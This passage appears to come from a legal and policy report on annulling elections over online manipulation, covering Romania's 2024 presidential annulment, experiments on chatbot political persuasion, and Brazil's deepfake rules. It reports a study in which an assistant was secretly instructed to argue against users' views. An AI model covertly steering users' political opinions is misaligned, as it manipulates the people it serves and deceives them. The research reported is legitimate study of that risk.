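Lasconi had an equally good claim to a hearing. No one accused her of manipulation, but the annulment took away the runoff place she had won by fewer than 3,000 votes. She condemned the decision at the time.

### Intelligence as evidence

Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes before the Romanian court ruled, so the court complied with the letter of the Commission's rule that classified intelligence may serve only as context. The rule is meant to let others verify the decision, and the court served that purpose less well. The public can read the accusation in a published note describing 25,000 coordinated accounts, but a candidate could not contest it without the list of accounts and the method used to link them.

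The same problem will arise in most cases of online manipulation. The platform and the intelligence services hold the best evidence, and neither likes to reveal how it detects fake accounts, partly because that would help the next manipulator. A court could appoint independent experts to examine the data in confidence and report on its reliability, but that would take longer than two days.

### Whose campaign was it?

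Users produce most of the support that a candidate receives on social media, so a judge must decide which of it belongs to the campaign. The Commission warned against inferring a violation from success, because a candidate who reaches far more people on TikTok than was possible on television has not necessarily broken any rule on spending or transparency. Third parties may raise money and express political views, subject to disclosure rules. The judge has to find that somebody broke a rule in giving or receiving support, and that the breach was significant enough to have influenced the outcome.

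According to the European Court, the Constitutional Court's Decision 32 described a manipulative use of digital technologies "by one candidate." The published summaries do not explain how the Constitutional Court linked the network of accounts to him. This gap matters less for the annulment, because a distorted result is unreliable even if the winner is blameless. The Commission accepts that interference by outsiders, including foreign states and social media companies, can distort a result as badly as a candidate's own misconduct. Who ran the campaign becomes central when deciding whether to bar a candidate from the next election, because a ban penalises a person.

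The court had a stronger basis for its ruling in labelling and campaign finance than in its finding of "massive disinformation", given the Commission's doubts about annulling an election over the content of messages. The Commission would apply the ordinary finance and transparency rules to online campaigns. Its declaration on digital technology and AI in elections calls on states to ensure that online political advertising is identified as such and names its sponsor. The Romanian court cited this declaration, which the Commission adopted at a meeting on 6 and 7 December 2024. The guidance was therefore at most a few hours old, and no candidate could have consulted it during the campaign. The duty to label advertisements, at least, already existed in Romanian law.

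### Why the European Court did not review the annulment

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. A committee of three judges unanimously declared his application inadmissible in a decision dated 11 February 2025 and published on 6 March. The judges did not rule on whether the annulment was justified, because they found that his complaints either fell outside the rights he invoked or were not properly argued.

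His main complaint relied on the right to free elections in Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights. This article protects the choice of the "legislature", so it covers a presidential election only if the president has substantial power to make laws. The European Court of Human Rights had never found that a head of state had such power. Romania's president cannot propose laws. He can send a law back to parliament once, but must then sign it within ten days, whatever parliament has decided. He can call a referendum, but the result does not bind parliament. The court concluded that these powers are checks on parliament and do not make the president part of the legislature.

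Georgescu also complained that he had been denied a fair hearing. The Convention's fair trial guarantee covers only disputes over civil rights and criminal charges. The court classed standing for president as a political right, and Decision 32 had not determined a criminal charge, so the guarantee did not apply. His complaint about the lack of any remedy failed along with the others. He had also invoked freedom of expression and association, but his lawyer offered no supporting facts or arguments, and the court declined to speculate about them.

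A candidate for parliament would have been in a much better position to challenge an annulment. The European Court has reviewed cancelled results in parliamentary elections, including in the Bulgarian case, where the results were cancelled over merely formal faults. Romania held a parliamentary election on 1 December 2024, a week after the presidential first round. If the Constitutional Court had annulled that vote on the same evidence, the European Court could have examined its reasons. When a presidential election is annulled, the national court's ruling is usually the final judicial decision, which makes the safeguards in the national procedure more important.

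### The rerun without Georgescu

Iohannis resigned in February 2025 under pressure from parliament, and the president of the Senate became interim president. Georgescu applied to stand again, but the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March. The Bureau concluded, relying on Decision 32, that he had broken the rules of the earlier election. The Constitutional Court upheld the rejection two days later.

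Most countries in the Venice Commission's 2009 survey would have let Georgescu stand again. The Commission noted that a criminal conviction can make a person ineligible, but he had none. In Decision 32, the Constitutional Court found the election defective without hearing him. In March the Bureau treated that decision as a finding about his personal conduct, which made the lack of a hearing in December a much more serious defect.

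One argument for the exclusion is that a candidate made famous by a manipulated campaign keeps that fame if he can stand in the repeated vote, so the annulment only delays the manipulator. A ban is the surest way to remove that advantage. But it also takes away the choice of supporters who had never seen a TikTok video, and it invites suspicion that the authorities annulled the election to get rid of the winner. A separate proceeding with its own evidence and a right of reply would have partly allayed that suspicion.

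George Simion, leader of the nationalist party Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), inherited much of Georgescu's support. He had come fourth in November 2024 with about 14%, but led the new first round on 4 May 2025 with 41%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, came second with 21% and won the runoff on 18 May by 53.6% to 46.4%. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul this result too, alleging foreign interference, and the court refused.

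Dan, who won the rerun, had not been a candidate in 2024, and Lasconi, one of the two finalists that year, won less than 3% of the vote in the rerun. The result is therefore not evidence of who would have won in 2024 without the TikTok campaign. Finding that out was never a realistic aim after six months of scandal, and the case for the rerun depends on whether the second election was itself fair.

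The drop in turnout that the Venice Commission associates with needless annulments did not occur. First-round turnout was about 53% in both the annulled election and the rerun, and it rose to about 65% in the May runoff. But turnout is a poor measure of trust, since people may vote because they are angry at the authorities. The candidate who most loudly condemned the annulment nearly tripled his share of the vote.

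### Who paid for the TikTok campaign

The intelligence notes had described a campaign in which influencers listed the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, while comments under their videos promoted Georgescu. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the payment for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate in the race. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu. Somebody may have hijacked its campaign by flooding the comments.

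If so, different people paid for the videos, redirected them and benefited from them. A court would blame Georgescu if it considered only who benefited, but a rival party if it considered who paid. The finding does not clear Georgescu, because it concerns only one of several campaigns, and his declaration of zero spending remains as implausible as before. But it shows that a few weeks of investigation can substantially change a case of this kind.

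In February 2025, prosecutors opened an investigation of Georgescu over matters that included false statements about his campaign funding. In March, they detained the man behind the TikTok account that had distributed the $381,000, on suspicion of bribing voters. In September, they charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to stir up violence after the annulment of 6 December 2024, which he denies. A conviction on that charge would not establish that he had won the first round by unlawful means, because the charge concerns later events.

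The European Commission is examining TikTok's own responsibility in a separate inquiry. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including to elections. The inquiry covers how coordinated or automated accounts can exploit TikTok's recommendation system, and how the company handles political advertising and paid political content. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it cannot alter an election result. The inquiry was still open in October 2026, almost two years after it began, whereas a court had taken two days to annul the election.

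### The dispute of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, AUR presented a report titled "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled". Its author, Laura Gherasim, is an AUR member of parliament who chairs the lower house's committee on abuses, corruption and petitions. The report is 432 pages long and took six months to research, according to AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026). Gherasim worked from official documents, the declassified notes, replies from state institutions and the Constitutional Court's case law. She had no access to classified material and no power to investigate fully, according to *Administrația Prezidențială reacționează la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor* (Crangasu, 2026).

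Gherasim concluded that no document she had examined contained proof that could justify the annulment. She also argued that Article 52 of Law 370/2004 sets the conditions for annulling a presidential election, and that the court ignored them and so usurped a power that neither the constitution nor any law had given it. Vremea Nouă's *Laura Gherasim în raportul anulãrii alegerilor* (2026) adds that she planned to send her findings to the prosecutor general and to ask for a committee to revise the electoral laws.

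The Presidential Administration replied the next day. Dan had become president through the rerun, so he had an obvious interest in its legitimacy. According to Crangasu, his staff argued that the court's constitutional duty to check the fairness of a presidential election would be meaningless if the court could not act on what it found. They added that Article 52 governs requests from candidates, and that an ordinary law cannot limit a power that comes from the constitution. This is a respectable argument about which law takes precedence, but it does not answer the Venice Commission's objection that such a large power should have clear rules. The Administration itself accepted that Romanian law in 2024 was not ready for the situation the court faced.

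The two sides' arguments about Russia partly addressed different questions. Gherasim stressed that state institutions knew in December 2024 that they had no proof of interference by a foreign state, although Iohannis had publicly blamed Russia. The Administration answered that the court had not based its decision on foreign interference, and Dan repeated on 27 November that Russian influence was not the legal ground (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). The court's three grounds confirm this. Many people in Romania and abroad had nevertheless understood the annulment as a response to a Russian attack, and the Venice Commission thought that the court appeared to have identified an attack on national sovereignty.

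The most important exchange was about evidence. The Administration admitted that the court's evidence had been incomplete, because there was no time to verify it thoroughly, but said that later checks had confirmed it. Gherasim argued that this admission proved her point, because a court's decision must be judged only on the evidence it had when it ruled, and later research cannot make it lawful.

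She has the stronger argument as a matter of legal principle. If later findings could justify a decision, a court could annul first and hope for proof. Georgescu was entitled to a ruling on the case as it stood on 6 December, and he could have been asked that week to explain his reported zero spending, the best evidence against him. But her rule also has a drawback. A well-hidden campaign may take months to trace, and the runoff comes two weeks after the first round. A court that always waits for complete evidence will let every such campaign succeed if its organisers start late enough.

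The court had a third option, which was to let the runoff take place and investigate before confirming the final result, a step it had to take anyway. This would have allowed a more thorough review, with somewhat more time and a hearing with the candidates present. But if Georgescu had won, annulling the election would have meant taking the presidency from a man whom a majority had just elected, which would probably have provoked a stronger backlash.

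The Administration also argued that the court did not have to measure the campaign's effect. "There is no need for the CCR [the court] to sociologically quantify the impact," it wrote. It considered a serious distortion of the process sufficient, and said the effect was evident anyway because a candidate who had polled at 3% two weeks before the vote won the first round with 23%.

The Administration has some support on quantification, since neither the Venice Commission nor North Carolina's election board required proof of an actual effect. But the North Carolina board had heard days of public testimony about the fraud, and Romania's court had no comparable record. The polling figures cannot substitute for one, because polls can miss a candidate's existing supporters and a lawful campaign that catches on late also produces a steep rise. The jump is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't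 show how much of the rise came from hidden promotion.

The best argument for the annulment is that a democracy that forbids secret campaign money and unmarked advertising must be able to act when someone appears to have used both on a large scale, and that acting is least disruptive before the winner takes office. The best argument against it is that the court cancelled the votes of 9.4 million people on untested evidence, without hearing the candidates, and that the authorities then used the same ruling to keep the first-round winner off the next ballot. Both arguments can be right, because a court could have found the same breaches, heard Georgescu and Lasconi, published its reasons for thinking the breaches probably changed who reached the runoff, and still ordered a new election.

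Dan had promised his own report on the annulment, but it had still not appeared when the two sides exchanged statements. AUR described it as a year and a half overdue. Lasconi said on 25 November that she did not expect it to be convincing (Antipa, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, despre raportul promis de Nicușor Dan privind anularea alegerilor*).

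## Can anyone show that AI persuasion changed a vote?

Romania's Presidential Administration saw no need to quantify the TikTok campaign's effect, but a court that asks whether manipulation probably changed the result needs some estimate. Several large experiments have tested how well chatbots can change people's political views, and they provide evidence of how AI persuasion affects the people it reaches. To apply that evidence to an election, a court must also know how many voters the campaign reached and how close the result was.

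### How many votes a campaign has to move

A campaign decided a race between two candidates if 2rs is greater than m. The margin, m, is the winner's lead as a share of all votes. The reach, r, is the share of voters who encountered the campaign. The net switching rate, s, is the share of those voters who switched to the winner because of the campaign, minus the share who switched away because of it. The formula includes a 2 because, as in the Austrian case, each vote that changes sides moves the gap by two.

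Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000 votes, or 1%. If an AI persuasion campaign reached 200,000 of those voters (20%), it decided the result if it switched a net total of more than 5,000 votes from the loser to the winner, or more than 2.5% of the people it reached. If it reached only 50,000 voters (5%), it would have had to switch more than 10% of them.

Changes in turnout count for half as much. Someone who votes only because of the campaign, or stays at home because of it, moves the gap by one vote. If t is the winner's net gain from turnout for each person reached, and r is now the number of people reached divided by the number of votes cast, because some of those reached did not vote, the result flips when rt exceeds m. In the same race, t would have to exceed 5%. A campaign that brings out equal numbers from both sides has a t of zero.

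Most campaigns do some of each, and the effects add up, so the full condition is r(2s + t) > m. With 20% reach and a 1% margin, neither a 1.5% switching rate nor a 2.5% turnout gain would reverse the result alone, but together they would.

### What the experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive chat moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of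 the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained.

If agreement shifts by 9 points on average, the share of people who switched sides could be more or less than 9%, and a court cannot work it out from the average alone. Someone who moves from 80 to 71 still agrees, while someone who moves from 54 to 45 has gone from agreeing to disagreeing.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what a court needs, because the study measured how people said they would vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The pro-Trump chatbot gave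 Trump a 2.2-point advantage. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) produced differences of 6 to 10 points, and of 11 to 13 points when the Polish participants considered a runoff.

These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, whereas a campaign argues only for its own. In the American experiment, Harris's lead over Trump differed by 5.3 points between the two groups. If each chatbot accounted for half of that difference, one alone moved the lead by about 2.6 points, which corresponds to a net switching rate of 1.3%.

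Among the Americans whose preference between the candidates had shifted, about a third of the shift remained more than a month later. But in a direct comparison of the two groups, the remaining difference in preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

According to the study's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study says instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The American result is therefore better evidence about covert persuasion than the summary suggests.

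The American chatbots won over mainly the other side's supporters. They raised their own side's stated likelihood of voting by about two points on a 100-point scale, but did not noticeably discourage opponents from voting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found a similar division when they measured a real action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chat raised the share who signed a genuine petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the chats that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A court therefore cannot work out t from even a very good study of opinions.

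### From a paid chat to ordinary use

These researchers all paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and paid them for at least ten conversations a week. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single chat in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

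Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. A broader index of opinion showed a small shift. A single overt chat moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the assistant seldom raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But among people who did receive at least one covert argument, the effect on the index was still only about a fifth of the overt chat's. The covert passages about basic income were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

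Velez and his coauthors chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, so a covert campaign about a well-known candidate might have even less effect. But they kept the assistant's instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and a company that trained a model for persuasion could have a larger one. The company's campaign would also be easier to catch, because even the restrained instructions led users to rate the assistant as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

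The table below gives the results as net switching rates, with the largest margin each rate could overturn if the campaign reached 20% of voters. The rates for candidates again assume that each of the two opposing chatbots accounted for half the difference.

| Type of contact | Net switching rate | Largest margin overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about a policy (Velez and colleagues) | 1%, possibly zero | 0.4% |
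| One chat about the US candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| One chat about the Canadian party leaders (Lin and colleagues) | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| One chat about the Polish runoff (Lin and colleagues) | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| One overt chat about a policy (Velez and colleagues) | 21% | 8.4% |

Except for the first row, these rates describe people who had finished a chat minutes earlier, and some of the effect would fade before polling day. A reach of 20% is also a very high assumption for a chatbot. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported the liberal candidate had an automated assistant text 1.1 million voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The assistant said it was automated, so this was open campaigning. Just over 10,000 people replied, fewer than 1%. Even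 if the chats had switched the votes of 21% of them, the margin would have moved by about 4,200 votes, or 0.2% in a race with two million voters.

A video feed reaches many more people than a chatbot does, but they pay much less attention. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary video that half the country watches may therefore matter more than a very persuasive chatbot that few people use.

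But the chat experiments are a poor guide to how much a video persuades each viewer. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some British participants a 200-word written message instead of a chat. Their views shifted about two thirds as much as those of participants who chatted, and they were paid to read the message. Someone scrolling through TikTok can skip a video after two seconds, and may see a rival's video next.

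A field experiment without AI gives a better idea of what happens in a social media feed. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied an $8.9 million programme that showed advertisements against Donald Trump to voters in five US states for eight months in 2020. The experiment covered two million people and found no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, Biden made a net gain of about 0.35 votes for every 100 people targeted. A programme with that effect that reached 20% of voters would overturn a margin of about 0.07%. These figures measure only turnout, so they leave out anyone who switched candidates.

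The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated exposure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that one short article or video clip can affect opinion for up to a week. It also concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect how the effects of several doses of partisan media build up. A campaign that shows people dozens of clips in the fortnight before a vote may therefore have a cumulative effect that no experiment has measured.

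### Applying the sum to Romania's first round

The two-candidate formula does not fit Romania's first round, because the top two candidates advanced to a runoff. Georgescu won 22.94% of the vote, Lasconi 19.18% and Ciolacu 19.15%. Georgescu would have missed the runoff only by finishing below both Lasconi and Ciolacu, so the number of votes he would have had to lose depends on which candidates would have received them.

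| Where the votes would have gone | Fall needed, in percentage points | Approximate votes | Share of his voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neither Lasconi nor Ciolacu | 3.8 | 350,000 | 17% |
| To all other candidates, in proportion to their results | 3.0 | 280,000 | 13% |
| To Lasconi and Ciolacu, almost equally | 2.5 | 235,000 | 11% |

The first row covers people who would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for a minor candidate. Giving all the votes to one of the two rivals barely changes the figure, because the candidate losing them would still have had to fall below the other rival.

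If the hidden campaign reached half of all voters, then on the middle assumption it would have needed to gain Georgescu at least six votes for every 100 people reached to put him in the runoff. In Canada, chatbots that were free to use facts gained their candidates between five and seven votes per 100 immediately after a conversation, so the TikTok videos would have had to work about as well as a personal chat. If the campaign reached only 20% of voters, it would have needed 15 votes per 100, far more than any of the candidate experiments produced.

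That comparison may understate the campaign's power. The experiments concerned leaders most people already had opinions about, whereas many Romanians had barely heard of Georgescu. Just learning that he existed could have won him votes. The evidence doesn't show whether the campaign decided his place in the runoff.

Second place was much easier to change, because Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. Even with Georgescu still in first place, Ciolacu would have reached the runoff if, without the hidden campaign, he had regained just over 2,740 more of Georgescu's voters than Lasconi did, a difference of about 0.13% of Georgescu's voters. A court that accepted any possible change in the finalists could have annulled the round on this ground alone, but a court that required a probable change would have needed evidence, perhaps from a survey, of which of the two those voters preferred. If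 most of them preferred Lasconi, she would still have come second.

### What the rise in the polls can show

If the poll that put Georgescu at 3% was accurate, he gained 20 points in two weeks. On the middle assumption, the hidden campaign needed to produce only about three of those points, or 15% of the rise, to put him in the runoff. A judge might find it quite plausible that it did. But if the poll was wrong and he started at 15%, the campaign would have had to produce 38% of a rise of only about eight points.

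The suspect TikTok accounts became very active in the same two weeks, but the timing also fits other explanations. News coverage of a rising candidate can attract more support, and a candidate's popularity can increase views rather than result from them. To separate these causes, researchers would need more than one national trend. They would have to compare people or places that the campaign reached heavily with similar ones that it hardly reached.

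The comparison must also isolate the effect of the unlawful act. If the wrong was a missing label, a court must ask how people would have voted had they seen the same video with a label, and many might have reacted in much the same way. The effect of deception is also hard to isolate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A court that attributes a campaign's whole effect to its lies will probably overstate their influence.

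### The records an estimate would need

Several organisations hold parts of the evidence.

- Exposure logs record which accounts received each video, when, and for how long they watched. The platform holds them.
- Account data, such as registration and device details, help to separate real viewers from fake ones and to link accounts run by the same people. The platform holds most of these data, while advertising agencies and payment companies can show who paid for the posts.
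- For a chatbot, the equivalent records are conversation logs and dated copies of the instructions it ran on. The developer or the company that deployed it has them.
- Election authorities have results for each polling station, and polling firms may have interviewed the same voters before and after the campaign.

Exposure logs matter most because the estimated effect depends on how many people are assumed to have seen the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how political blame affects donations, calculates a persuasion rate: of the people reached who would not have acted without the message, the share who acted because of it. For the same donations, the rate is 0.94% if the message could have reached everyone and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. A persuasion rate is also higher than a net switching rate for the same campaign because it leaves out people who were already convinced,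 so a court should not put it directly into the flip formula.

A staggered release allows a comparison that a national poll doesn't. Suppose a set of videos reaches one county ten days before the vote and a similar county only in the last three days. If a poll taken between those dates finds that the candidate has gained five points in the first county and one in the second, the four-point difference is an estimate of the videos' effect. The estimate is valid only if support would have changed equally in both counties without the videos. A recommendation system undermines that assumption by sending videos first to the people most likely to enjoy them. A test in which the platform randomly chose which users saw certain recommendations would provide better evidence.

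Outsiders have much less to work with. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), which uses the Romanian election as a case study in access to platform data, notes that journalists could analyse TikTok only by scraping it or using third-party tools. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) uses public posts to estimate that seeing a particular stance made users 22 to 52 percentage points more likely to express it later. But the highest figure, for pro-Russian posts, rests on 21 exposed users, who may already have leaned that way. The study also measured what people posted, which may differ from how they voted.

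Even excellent records may leave a small effect uncertain. Velez and his coauthors controlled the chatbot, assigned people at random and asked them directly, and 2,566 participants completed the final survey. Their estimate of 1 percentage point still had a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Ruling out zero would have taken about seven times as many people. A court has no random assignment and cannot see individual votes, so it can seldom confirm a one-point effect, although an effect that small could decide a close race.

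Logs can more easily rule out an effect than prove one. If TikTok's records showed that fewer than 235,000 Romanian voters had seen the hidden campaign's videos, those videos could not by themselves have put Georgescu in the runoff, however persuasive they were, though they could still have decided whether he faced Lasconi or Ciolacu.

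## Brazil: removing the winner instead of repeating the campaign

Brazil's electoral courts can act against a manipulated campaign without estimating how many votes it changed, so even a landslide winner can lose office. If the abuse was serious enough, they cancel the registration of the candidate who gained from it, or take away the candidate's seat after the vote, without annulling the rest of the election.

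The main legal basis is Article 22 of Complementary Law 64/1990, which covers abuse of power and misuse of the media in campaigns. A candidate who directly benefited from the abuse loses their registration or seat, and anyone who took part in it becomes ineligible to run for office for eight years.

### The rules on deepfakes

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE in Portuguese) oversees elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges electoral disputes. In February 2024 it added rules on AI to Resolution 23.610/2019, which governs campaign advertising. *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* (Leite and Azeredo, 2025) reproduces the new articles. Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI-generated images and sound if they say so clearly and name the technology.

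Article 9-C bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false or out-of-context claims and could upset the balance of the election. It separately bans using deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy, even if the person depicted has agreed to it. It defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

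Under the same article, breaking either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate loses their registration or mandate. The courts have not read the article literally. Under a literal reading, a winner could lose the seat over a single deepfake, however few people saw it.

For the 2026 general election, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) left Article 9-C unchanged but tightened the rules around it. From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI-generated content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. A judge may also reverse the burden of proof if it would be excessively hard for the complainant to prove that a clip is synthetic. The accused must then show how and at what stage they used AI, and that the information is true. A campaign that made the clip should have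 the original files, but someone who only forwarded it may have no evidence to offer.

### The Francischini decision

The leading case on removal predates these rules and did not involve AI. Fernando Francischini, a federal deputy standing for the state assembly of Paraná, broadcast live on Facebook on 7 October 2018, while Brazilians were voting in the first round of a general election. He told viewers that two voting machines were rigged or tampered with and that officials had seized them.

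According to the TSE's judgment in *Recurso Ordinário Eleitoral nº 0603975-98*, more than 70,000 people watched the video live, and it had six million views within about five weeks. Officials had in fact replaced the two machines because of isolated faults. An audit attended by technicians from Francischini's party found nothing wrong.

Francischini won his seat with 427,749 votes, or 7.51% of the total. Paraná's regional electoral court dismissed the case against him. All of its judges held that social networks were not "media" under Article 22, and two of them rejected the abuse charge because they saw no proof that he had gained electorally.

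On 28 October 2021, the TSE overturned that ruling by six votes to one, according to Correio Braziliense's *Marques contraria o TSE* (2022). The court held that social networks count as media and that unfounded attacks on the voting system are an abuse when a candidate benefits from them. It judged the gravity of the abuse by the nature of the false claims and the size of the audience. Congresso em Foco described him as the first politician in Brazil to lose office for spreading fake news.

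The TSE called Francischini's gains indisputable because the polls were still open and people could watch on their phones, but its summary of the judgment doesn't estimate them. Under the outcome test, he would almost certainly have kept his seat. Paraná's assembly has 54 members, so each seat corresponded to about 105,000 votes. Even if all 70,000 live viewers had voted for him only because of the broadcast, he would still have had more than 350,000 votes without them.

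His defence pointed out that the broadcast began 22 minutes before the polls closed, and that most witnesses either did not know what the video contained or had watched it after the vote. The dissenting judge, Carlos Horbach, considered the conduct reprehensible but not serious enough to undermine the election's legitimacy, according to O Popular's *TSE cassa deputado bolsonarista que espalhou fake news sobre urnas em 2018*.

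These objections are convincing if the harm lay in the votes Francischini won. But the majority was also concerned about public trust in the voting machines, which a false claim can damage without winning anyone a vote. *Cassação de mandato e fake news* (Ferreira, 2023), a law review article on the case, describes such attacks on the electoral courts as part of the background to the attempted coup of 8 January 2023. Removing Francischini punished one such attack and may have deterred others, but it could not by itself restore trust in the machines.

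Francischini also had a reasonable complaint that he lacked fair warning. The TSE described the legal question as unprecedented, yet applied its ruling to a broadcast made three years earlier. One regional judge had found an abuse but refused to punish it, citing the constitutional rule that protects elections from late changes in the law. Prosecutors replied that the law had always forbidden abuse of power. Francischini could hardly have thought it proper to claim falsely that voting machines had been seized, but he had less reason to expect that he would lose his seat over a Facebook broadcast.

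On 2 June 2022, Supreme Court justice Kassio Nunes Marques gave Francischini his seat back. A panel of the same court reversed that decision five days later, according to Congresso em Foco's *Segunda Turma do STF anula decisão de Nunes Marques*.

### What happens to the votes and the seat

Brazilian state deputies, federal deputies and city councillors win their seats by proportional representation. Officials divide the valid votes by the number of seats to get the electoral quotient, and each party receives roughly one seat for each full quotient of votes it wins. The party's candidates with the most personal votes take those seats. A very popular candidate can therefore win seats for party colleagues who would not have won on their own.

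Suppose 100,000 people vote for a ten-seat council, so the quotient is 10,000 votes per seat. A party with 40,000 votes gets four seats. If a court annuls 25,000 of those votes because they went to one candidate, 75,000 valid votes remain and the quotient falls to 7,500. The party's remaining 15,000 votes are worth two seats. It has lost two seats because of one person's conduct, and its rivals have gained two without receiving more votes.

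Much the same happened in Paraná. The TSE annulled Francischini's votes, which were worth about four seats, and ordered the seats recalculated without a new election. Brasil de Fato reports that three other deputies from his party lost their seats as a result and four new deputies took office.

The court could have removed Francischini and let his party keep the votes. The party's next candidate would have taken his seat, and his three colleagues would have kept theirs. This would have fitted the principle of minimum interference better. The counterargument is that a party could then recruit a popular liar, lose only the liar and keep the other seats. But the TSE's own account of the case concerned one man's broadcast, and his three colleagues lost their seats too.

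A mayor's office is different because there is only one seat, and recalculating the votes cannot show whom the removed mayor's voters would have chosen instead. Under Article 224 of Brazil's Electoral Code, removing an elected mayor leads to a new election, however many votes the court has annulled. If less than six months of the term remain, the new election is indirect, without a popular vote. Removal therefore avoids a repeat election only in legislative races. When a mayoral election is repeated, the candidate whom the court has made ineligible cannot run.

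### Deepfakes in the 2024 municipal elections

Brazil elected mayors and councillors in October 2024, the first elections under the AI rules. Leite and Azeredo searched the regional electoral courts' rulings from March to December 2024 for the term "artificial intelligence" and found 310, not all of which dealt with the new rules. They discuss eight in detail. In three, the court found no violation. In four, it found the content unlawful, although one of these concerned misleadingly edited photographs of a parade. Only in the eighth had a judge ordered a loss of office, and the regional court overturned that order.

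In that case, from Minas Gerais, the first judge found that a council candidate had used a deepfake against a rival. The judge made her ineligible for eight years, fined her R$50,000 and ordered that she lose the mandate if she took up a seat as a substitute. The regional court set the judgment aside because no expert had examined the audio. The appeal judge could tell that someone had cut the video, but not whether AI had altered the voice.

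In Pernambuco, by contrast, the court upheld a R$20,000 fine on two people without expert evidence because it considered the speech obviously faked. It also held that who had made the videos did not matter, since screenshots showed the two sharing them. Courts can reasonably demand better proof before removing someone from office than before imposing a fine. The 2026 rule on the burden of proof makes it easier to establish a violation, but taking someone's mandate merely because they could not prove a clip genuine would be hard to justify.

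Courts also considered how widely a fake had spread. In Sergipe, a video used a faked voice to make a mayoral candidate appear to praise an opponent. The court accepted that the video was manipulated but found no evidence that it had spread far enough beyond WhatsApp groups to unbalance the race. A court in Maranhão did find a violation when a deepfake appeared in an open WhatsApp group with more than 700 members.

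Leite and Azeredo chose cases for their legal interest, so their study cannot show how often deepfakes led to fines or how many winners lost office. But the fines that reached the TSE suggest that a winning candidate may keep office even when the use of a deepfake is proven. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. He won the election by less than one percentage point. In *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the TSE upheld a fine of R$15,000.

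The penalty was mild partly because the complaint against Leitão was about irregular advertising, which the law punishes with a fine. Removing a winner requires a finding of abuse, usually in a separate investigation that considers how serious the conduct was. A video of Tom Cruise backing a mayor in north-eastern Brazil probably fooled few people, so the fine seems proportionate. But it is small compared with the benefit of winning, and many candidates would risk the same fine to use a convincing fake.

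### The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro

In the Leitão case, the TSE unanimously held that a deepfake is unlawful whether or not it could mislead voters, but it changed the definition less than four months later.

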